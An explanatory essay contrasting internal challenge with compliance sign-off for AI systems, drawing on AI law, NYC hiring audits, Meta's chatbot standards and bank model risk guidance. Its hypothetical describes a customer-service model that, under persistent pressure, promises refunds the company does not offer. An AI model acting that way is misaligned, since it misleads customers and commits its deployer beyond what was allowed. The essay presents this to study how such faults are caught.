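# Internal challenge functions for AI systems: who can contest a model's behaviour, and how this differs from compliance sign-off

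## What internal challenge is, and how it differs from sign-off

An internal challenge function is a person or group inside an organisation whose job is to dispute how an AI system behaves, or the case for using it, and to seek changes such as a retrained model, a narrower use, a delay or a cancelled launch. Compliance sign-off is a recorded approval stating that a system or process meets listed legal or internal requirements. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can have both. So can deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, whether or not they built it. People easily confuse the two because both involve someone other than the builder reviewing a system, often using the same documents.

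### One update, two reviews

A hypothetical chain of appliance shops uses an AI model to answer customers' messages, and its product team wants to switch to a newer version on Monday.

A compliance reviewer opens the file for an AI model. Company rules require a privacy assessment, the vendor's description of the model, and a test report showing that the model answered at least 95% of 500 standard questions correctly. The file contains all three, and the model scored 97%. She does her job properly by checking the dates and version numbers before she signs.

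A challenger reads the same file and wonders how the model handles customers who don't stop at one question. No rule requires him to test this, but he writes forty conversations in which the owner of a broken washing machine, long out of warranty, keeps arguing. The model's first answer always gives the returns policy correctly, but in nine conversations, by the sixth message, it has offered a refund that the company doesn't give. He asks the product team to hold the update until the model passes refund disputes to a human.

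The worry behind his test is real. Kumari (2026) reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic has called for testing across whole conversations, because single-prompt tests and counts of refusals may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. The deployer can also be held responsible for a wrong answer. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes a February 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule for claiming a bereavement discount.

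The two reviews of the shop's update differ in five ways:

| | Compliance sign-off | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the file meet the listed requirements? | Does the model behave acceptably, and should we use it for this? |
| Evidence used | The documents and test results that the rules call for | Model behaviour: what the system does in testing or use, whatever its documents claim |
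| Power held | To give or withhold approval | To seek a change, and sometimes to force one |
| Timing | A fixed point, usually before release | Any stage, including after approval |
| Success | A complete and accurate record | A fix for a real problem, or a rejection with good reasons |

Sign-off depends on criteria fixed in advance. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main standard-setter, defines assurance, a broader idea, as a statement meant to raise confidence in something "when compared to established criteria". A challenger may dispute the criteria themselves. At the appliance chain, the objection is partly to the model and partly to the rule that 500 isolated questions were enough. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, similarly distinguishes compliance audits, which evaluate a company against laws, standards or principles, from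 risk audits, which look for new risks in a more open-ended way.

The compliance reviewer may well have more formal power than the challenger, since the system can't launch without her signature. But she can refuse only over something on her list, and on Thursday nothing was missing. The challenger can object to anything, though his objection may bind nobody. Bank supervisors, from whom the term comes, treat this as a defect. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the people who carry out "effective challenge" need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change, so a challenger who can only write memos doesn't meet its standard.

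A signature records what the organisation knew on the day. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that estimates of how likely and how severe a model's harms are can change throughout its life as new information comes in, and recommends that evaluations reflect the latest estimate and the level of confidence in it. An organisation can partly keep up with new information by repeating its approvals, but a repeated approval against the old list would still miss the washing-machine conversations.

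Success is also much easier to measure for sign-off than for internal challenge. When a challenger reports no problems, the report can read the same whether the model is good or the challenger didn't look carefully enough to find its flaws.

Sign-off is no less valuable than challenge, because a challenger chooses what to look at and so leaves gaps. The man who spent his week on refund disputes could easily have missed that the new vendor stores customers' messages in a country where the company may not send them. A routine compliance checklist catches that. An organisation may need both functions because neither is a good substitute for the other.

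### When someone can contest a model's behaviour

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from data collection and processing through statistical modelling and testing to deployment and monitoring. A division into five stages works better for disputes about behaviour: training, evaluation, internal deployment, release and live use.

A developer shapes a model in training through its choices of data, size and feedback. A challenger can dispute those choices before the company has spent the money, and some are hard to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose parameters anyone can download. Its first example of a decision that no one can revise after release is the curation of training data, since hostile material in the data can compromise a model's safety training. A deployer that buys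 its model usually does so after these choices have been made, and it may not be able to see what went into the model. The Federal Reserve warns banks that a vendor may not give them the underlying code, data or methodology.

In evaluation, the developer or deployer tests the model to decide whether it performs well enough for its purpose. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the major choices at this stage include which metrics to use and which groups of people to test the model for. A challenger can contest both choices. For example, an average score of 97% could hide a much lower score for customers writing in their second language.

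Internal deployment means use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the model is publicly released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) counts testing models as internal use, along with using them to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate or monitor other models. The same paper says outsiders have trouble assessing any of this because they often need direct access to the developer's systems and practices. Inside challengers are therefore probably more important at this stage than at any other, and a sign-off tied to public release comes too late to cover it.

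Release is when a developer makes the model available to outsiders, or a deployer makes it available to customers or staff. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw or replace it after release. But if the parameters can be downloaded, copies spread and the developer largely loses track of them, so release may be the last moment at which a challenge can have much effect.

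Live use then brings evidence that no test could supply, such as complaints, logs and odd cases, but it also brings new causes of trouble. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that modern systems usually combine several models with data sources, software and other automated systems, so testing a single model before deployment doesn't cover the whole. At the appliance chain, someone could reorganise the returns database and change the answers customers get without changing the model. The challenger now has better evidence but a harder request to make, because customers and staff have come to rely on the system and stopping it would cause more disruption.

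### The three lines model

Many organisations already assign risk work using the IIA's three lines model. The first line is the people who build and run a product, and they own its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, legal compliance and security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of both and answer to the board.

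At the appliance chain, the product team is the first line, and the compliance reviewer and the challenger are both in the second. A year later, an auditor might ask whether anyone acted on the challenger's objections. Schuett applies the scheme to AI companies, putting research leads and product managers in the first line and risk, legal and compliance teams mostly in the second. He adds that lawyers who are responsible for ensuring compliance, rather than only advising on it, can belong to the first line.

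The three lines model does not separate challenge from sign-off. In the IIA's 2020 version, the second line's objectives include compliance with laws, and its tasks include "challenge". Under this version, one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties, and second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

The IIA replaced that version on 8 July 2026, as its *Statements of Position* page records. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, with second-line specialists keeping enough separation from the first line to notice patterns and emerging risks. The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, prefers the new description of the second line, which centres on expertise, support, monitoring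 and challenge, to earlier talk of overseeing the first. But he thinks it now fits almost anyone, including finance staff and production supervisors. This matters for AI systems because, if challenge is a small part of everyone's job, no particular person may be responsible for it.

These roles also overlap in practice. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a late-2025 survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals. About 72% worked in organisations that use the model to define second-line and third-line roles, and 32% said their head of internal audit also had some second-line responsibilities. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures don't show what AI developers do.

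The model therefore allows the appliance chain to give sign-off and challenge to the same person, and a small company may have little choice. But the two tasks are still different. The checklist has a deadline and a signature box, while the open-ended test has neither, so the test will probably be put off in a busy week.

Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines model helps organisations meet their risk objectives and found none, though he notes that this isn't evidence that the model fails. He doubts that the structure is enough to find the gaps in a company's handling of risk without people who are able and willing to look for them. Even with both, he thinks, the company may miss gaps if its units don't share information.

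### The four links of a successful challenge

For a challenge to change anything, someone must see the problem and raise it with another person who could take it further. Someone with the power to act must then read or hear the concern, not just be sent it, and must act on it.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that when a model has a real problem, the chance that someone inside the organisation sees it is 0.8. If someone sees it, the chance that anyone raises it is 0.7. If someone raises it, the chance that a person with power hears it is 0.6, and if such a person hears it, the chance of action is 0.5. Each figure is conditional on the step before, so the chance of completing the chain is their product:

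0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168

Out of 1,000 real problems, staff see 800, raise 560, bring 336 to someone with power, and get action on 168. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but about five in six problems go uncorrected.

If objections go to a committee that seldom meets, the third link, the chance of a hearing, might drop from 0.6 to 0.02. The product then falls to 0.0056, or between five and six corrections per 1,000 problems. Hiring testers who see every problem would raise the first link from 0.8 to 1, but the product would rise only to 0.007, which is 1.4 more corrections per 1,000 problems. Even if seeing, raising and acting all became certain, the product would be only 0.02, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Raising the third link from 0.02 to 0.12, with the others at their original values, gives 0.0336, or six times as many corrections.

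Real offices are more complicated than this calculation, partly because the links affect each other. Staff who have seen earlier objections ignored may stop raising new ones, so a weak third link can weaken the second, and repairing the third may help more than the calculation suggests. Adding a second route to someone with power also changes the result. If two independent routes each have a 0.6 chance of a hearing, the chance that at least one works is 0.84, and the original 0.168 rises to about 0.235. The gain is smaller if both routes end with the same executive, because they are then not independent.

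The chain also counts only real problems. A manager who acted on every objection would score 1 on the last link but would also block many harmless updates, so a high score alone doesn't show good judgement.

Real values for the links are hard to obtain. The minutes of boards and risk committees are a partial source. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists these minutes, including "challenges raised, and decisions taken", among the evidence an auditor should see. They could help estimate how often people with power act on what they hear, but they don't record problems that employees saw and never mentioned.

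## What compliance sign-off checks and what it can miss

A compliance sign-off begins with a requirement from a law, a contract or the company's own rules. Someone turns the requirement into a control, which is an action or technical limit that staff can apply and check. Applying the control produces a document, which a named person approves and the company keeps.

The appliance chain's original requirement was presumably something like "the model must answer customers correctly". Nobody can check that directly, so a manager turned it into the test of 500 standard questions. The compliance reviewer signed the test report and stored it where an auditor could find it.

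The model was required to answer customers correctly, but the reviewer's signature confirmed only that the percentage it got right on 500 questions was high enough. She could do her whole job without reading any of the model's answers. Some narrowing of the requirement is unavoidable, because nobody can sign off on one as loose as "answer correctly". But how much assurance the signature gives then depends largely on the choice of control, and the person who signs often didn't make that choice.

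### What a signature is good for

The appliance chain tests every update with the same 500 questions, so it can compare each version with the last, and a product manager in a hurry can't pick an easier test. A different reviewer would probably reach the same result from the same file. The challenger's forty conversations are less repeatable because they depend heavily on what he thought to try.

The file also helps when something goes wrong. If a customer complains in March about a refund the model promised in January, the company can look up which version was running, what the tests had found and who approved it. Some rules set how long companies must keep such records. A new Illinois law requires a developer to keep its safety audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

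Sign-off also sets a minimum standard, which matters most for teams that would otherwise skip the dull work. A named approver has a reason to read the file before signing, because everyone knows whom to question. Group approval can be weaker, since each member may assume that someone else read the difficult pages.

### What current rules ask for

A rule can require a company to write a document, appoint a competent person or give someone the power to delay a launch. A company can write a document in an afternoon, but finding a competent person may take months, and delaying a launch has a downside for the company every time. So it's worth checking which of these each rule requires.

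The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to run a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions, including who in management and among other staff is responsible for what. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers.

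Articles 14 and 26 require that someone have power over a system in live use, but neither gives a worried employee at the provider any say over its release. Some human reviewers also have authority in their job descriptions but not in practice. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

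Commitment 8 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is mainly about people. This part of the Code covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, those that could cause large-scale harm. The Code is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a provider may show in some other way that it meets the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission's power to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026.

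A company that signs the Code must assign responsibility for managing these risks, and the Code describes an arrangement that satisfies this requirement. A board committee or an independent council oversees how the risks are managed, and executives in charge of areas such as research or products own the risks. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors the work. Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the work is adequate. Boards must also oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to these people. Information and computing power are easy to overlook, but testers can't do much without access to the model and computing time.

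Commitment 8 doesn't specify whose view prevails when the monitoring executive wants to delay a model and the head of research doesn't. The most relevant part is its examples of a healthy risk culture, which include open "challenge of decisions", reports that managers act on, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are indicators, and the Code doesn't require any particular one. They are probably more informative than the organisation chart, though, because a company could fill every role on the chart and still do badly in the survey.

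The chart is easy to produce. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has put an editable template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), in the public domain. It has headings for risk analysis, model evaluations and defining responsibilities. A template like this is useful, particularly to a small company that might otherwise forget a topic, but a company can finish the document before anyone named in it has done any of the work.

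Illinois adds an independent auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects whistleblowers. Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, must publish a safety framework. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists internal governance and the risks of internal use among the required topics, so the framework must cover models that are never released to the public. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that, from 2028, these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict, and must judge whether the company substantially complies with the Act and assess its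 internal controls.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. Whether an audit shows this depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor could test the controls properly by tracing five staff objections from the past year to their outcomes, or could review only how well the controls are described. The first audits under the Act are more than a year away, so nobody knows which approach will be normal.

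*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found in December 2025 that assurance at frontier AI companies mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as tests of particular model capabilities and security certificates. It found little evidence that anyone was checking governance as a whole, or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Cost is a poor reason for this gap, because the paper rates audits of decision rights (the rules on who may approve, delay, change or stop a system) as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves.

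The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the least legal force, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could matter a great deal, because a board can overrule a chief executive.

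| Provision | What it mainly asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A power to override or interrupt a live system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 17 | A document: the written quality management system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A competent person with authority over a live system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Competent people with set responsibilities and resources | Already, for companies that signed |
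| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework and a competent outside auditor | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

### Why an organisation might keep a control it doesn't use

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations create departments, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect to see them. A hospital or school without the expected structures looks negligent, whether or not they would improve its work. But following every expected procedure can get in the way of that work, and different outsiders may expect conflicting things. Organisations cope by separating their formal policies from what their staff do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep the structures visible, let staff do the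 job as they think best, and avoid checking too closely whether the work matches the policies.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people mostly assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing what their job titles suggest. A compliance reviewer could sincerely trust the test report, and a product manager could sincerely trust the reviewer, even if neither has looked at the model.

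Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied this thinking to employment discrimination in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 American organisations. She argued that civil rights law was vague about what employers had to do, dealt more with procedures than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers responded with anti-discrimination offices and written policies that served as visible symbols of compliance, and managers had wide freedom to decide what compliance meant. She later argued that judges came to treat such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, so employers' own version of compliance entered the law.

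A symbolic office may still be useful. Someone hired for show may take the job seriously and push for changes, which is much easier when the office already exists. Edelman's work gives a reason to examine what an office's staff do, not just whether the office exists, but it doesn't show that symbolic offices have no effect.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes close to the conditions Edelman described. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, and the city has relied on complaints to enforce it.

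The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb. An employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.3 could comply with Local Law 144 by posting the result and notifying its candidates, though it might well violate other laws. Early news coverage mistakenly described Local Law 144 as making companies prove that their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist.

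For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices among what the students found. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

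The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use an automated tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, so two employers with the same model can have different duties. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law.

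The missing audits are therefore weak evidence of decoupling, but the posted ones are more suggestive. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because posting it can help someone sue them, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues say that selective posting would fit their data, but that the data can't prove it.

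If employers did hold back bad results, Meyer and Rowan's theory only partly fits, because in it organisations avoid looking closely at their own work. These employers would have looked and then kept quiet about what they found. An internal challenger at such a company would already have the evidence but would need someone willing to act on it.

Even a posted audit may be inconclusive. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that missing demographic data could hide ratios below 0.8. Suppose, adding some invented figures to their example, that a tool advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, along with 10 of another 40 applicants who left the question about sex blank. The audit leaves those 40 out and reports a ratio of 0.8. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 / 140, or about 0.36, and the ratio would fall to about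 0.71. If all 40 were men, the ratio would rise to about 0.93. An auditor could calculate the reported ratio correctly and still not know whether the ratio for all applicants was below 0.8.

The law has also weakened comparability and traceability, which are usually strengths of sign-off. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that its rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits may not be comparable. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the earlier result from public view.

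In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, which is a serious fault in a system that relies on complaints.

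The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither when it judged possible violations. This is the clearest sign of decoupling in the New York evidence. Sign-off also failed by its own standard. The Comptroller worked from the same posted audits, so a careful reviewer following the workbook could probably have found many of the same problems without being an exceptional challenger.

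The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures for handling complaints. It also agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. A demonstration, unlike a posted summary, would let its staff see some of a tool's behaviour directly.

### Meta's chatbot standards

A better checklist doesn't help if the standard behind it is wrong. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, and Global News carried the story in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering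 staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that the company had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies already banned content that sexualises children, but admitted the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

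A contractor who checked a chatbot's replies against this document would have approved a romantic conversation with a child, even if he kept excellent records. Only someone willing to dispute the standard could have caught the problem.

If Stone's account is right, Meta had a policy that banned these conversations and a working document that allowed them. This resembles decoupling, except that the practice that departed from the policy was also in writing and had its own approvals. Anyone who compared the two texts could have seen the conflict.

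Reuters' account of the approvals rests on the document, which doesn't establish who read which pages, whether anyone objected, or whether someone added the examples later. The document is 200 pages long and several departments approved it, so each may have read only the parts it knew about. A less charitable guess is that people read the passages and approved them.

Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them, so the challenge that worked came from outside the company. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* reports that the company later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romantic subjects with teenagers. Stone said Meta hadn't revised other passages Reuters had pointed out. The company also declined to share the updated document, so outsiders couldn't check what the new standards allowed.

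## How banks define effective challenge to a model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much money they could lose on a bad day. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives two main reasons these models cause harm. A model may contain errors, or people may misuse a sound model or misunderstand its limits. Either problem can stay hidden for years in a calm market, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

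The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the 2011 guidance, usually called SR 11-7, three years after a financial crisis. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says banks' models had underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and attributes part of the damage to a lack of independent challenge. SR 11-7 refers more vaguely to the experience of the past several years. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, which means verifying that a model performs as expected. SR 11-7 also covered how banks build, use and govern their models.

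Supervisors also had another reason to want critics from outside the business. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that favour them. A trader will complain if a model overstates his risk, because that stops him from trading. If the model understates his risk, he can take larger positions and has little reason to report the error.

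### Incentives, competence and influence

SR 11-7 defines effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives concern what reviewers gain or lose by objecting. Reviewers generally shouldn't be people who built the model, use it in their work or have a stake in whether it passes. The FDIC text suggests that banks tie reviewers' pay and performance ratings directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are. This is hard to do well, because a bonus for each fault found would reward trivial objections and a bonus for finishing on time would reward approvals. So someone has to judge the reviews, which may take nearly as much skill as writing them.

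Separate reporting lines can help, but the guidance says independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". It lets developers do some of the validation, as long as an independent person examines their work and adds to it. Developers often know best where a model is weak, so excluding them entirely would waste useful knowledge.

Competence means both technical skill and familiarity with the business. A good statistician could check every equation in a mortgage model and still miss that the bank recently relaxed its lending rules, so new borrowers no longer resemble those in the model's data. Reviewers can learn a great deal from the developer, but they can't rely on the developer alone.

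Reviewers need influence to get a model changed. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and the person they report to needs enough stature to get problems fixed promptly. Under the guidance, titles, rank and reporting lines count as signs of influence, and so does a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. The record seems to me the better evidence, because a bank can give anyone a title, though a bank with excellent developers might have few such cases.

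The guidance supports this influence by recommending that staff who control model risk have authority to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are resolved. Staff can grant temporary exceptions to the normal validation process, but these need controls, such as a deadline for completing the validation.

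The three conditions match the four links described earlier fairly well. Competence helps a reviewer see a problem, incentives affect whether she raises it, and influence affects whether anyone hears her and acts on it.

Internal auditors assess the main reviewers' objectivity, competence and standing, and whether those reviewers have good reasons to report faults. An auditor who has helped to validate models shouldn't help assess the overall system, because they would be assessing their own work.

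### JPMorgan and the London Whale

Less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model that made a very risky portfolio look much safer. The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. One of the office's London traders, whom rivals called the London Whale, held positions big enough to move the market in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion in 2012. JPMorgan's task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did so in March.

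The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office was over its limit. Selling some positions would have lowered its VaR, but the office was also developing a new VaR model that its staff expected to produce a much lower figure.

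JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, was supposed to examine the new model independently and decide whether the bank could use it. The investment office's staff pressed for a quick answer. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought this may have made them more willing to overlook problems.

The reviewers required only limited back-testing, a comparison of a model's forecasts with what later happened. They also didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. They approved it at the end of January, and the office's reported VaR fell by about half. A drop that large was a strong reason to find out why the two models' results differed, even though it didn't prove that the new model was wrong.

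The task force also criticised the resources behind the model. The person who built it had never built a VaR model, and he didn't get the support he asked for. He worked for the investment office, whose risk the model would measure. Staff ran the calculation through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting figures by hand. The review group noticed that this could cause mistakes but approved the model anyway, relying on a plan to automate the process. The investment office never completed the automation.

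One of the spreadsheets did contain a mistake. It measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result would be about 4.8% when it should have been about 9.5%. Because the sum is twice the average, the spreadsheet halved every movement it measured this way and made the market look less volatile than it was.

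The task force said only that this mistake probably lowered the reported VaR. The mistake may not fully explain why the figure halved, because the new model also used a different method from the old one.

Proper back-testing can expose an error like this even if nobody opens the spreadsheet. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The correct 95% VaR is then about 1.645σ. A model that halves σ gives a VaR of about 0.82σ, which losses exceed on about 21% of days. Over 40 trading days, the bank would expect two losses above its VaR but see about eight. In real markets, extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies and tend to arrive together. Under the FDIC text, banks should therefore check whether the losses cluster, as well as count them.

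The VaR model was only one of the controls that failed. The Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio repeatedly exceeded other risk limits, which managers tended to raise or ignore, and that the OCC didn't follow up on warnings in the bank's own reports. The task force found that the investment office's risk managers lacked the staff and structure to manage the portfolio. JPMorgan abandoned the new model in May, so a better review in January might have slowed the trading without preventing all of the loss.

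I think influence failed most clearly. The review group could withhold approval and knew about a serious weakness, but it relied on a promise and let the model be used. Competence failed in part, because declining to compare the two models was poor analysis, although haste may explain some of it. Incentives at the investment office were plainly bad, because a lower VaR let the traders take more risk. The reviewers' own incentives are harder to judge. They came under pressure even though they were separate on the organisation chart.

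### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's notice of the same guidance is *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. Under the guidance, challengers should have the expertise, independence and standing described earlier.

Expertise and standing closely match the older terms competence and influence, but independence is narrower than incentives. A reviewer who reports to a different executive from the developers could still have a bonus that depends on quick approvals. The new text doesn't discuss reviewers' pay, and it mentions incentives only as a possible source of conflict between groups such as developers and validators.

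| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Tie it to the quality of reviews | Not discussed |
| Skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of the business | Technical knowledge and modelling expertise |
| Rank | Authority to challenge, and a superior with enough stature | Standing and influence to bring about change |
| Evidence of influence | Models changed because of validation | No test given |
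| Routine review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Where a lack of data or other limits prevent validation, with extra controls | Can include an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

The Federal Reserve says in the new guidance that the quality of validation depends on the review's rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". SR 11-7 had already told banks to judge independence by results, so this is a change of emphasis. JPMorgan's experience supports the change, because its separate review group didn't produce a rigorous review. But rigour is harder to inspect than reporting lines. If a bank merges its developers and validators, an examiner may have to read the reviews closely to find out whether reviewers still challenge the developers' work.

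I'm less comfortable with letting banks use a model before validation because of an urgent business need. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should pay more attention to such a model's limitations and consider controls, such as limits on its use. But the investment office could easily have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its limit.

The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. The older guidance, by contrast, described spreadsheets that staff build themselves as particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would presumably still count as a model because it applied statistical theory. But its known mistake was in simple arithmetic, so a reviewer would need to treat the spreadsheets as part of the model to find it.

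SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance set a general threshold of $1 billion.

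The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can still cover a machine-learning model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that discusses the loan. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their existing risk management.

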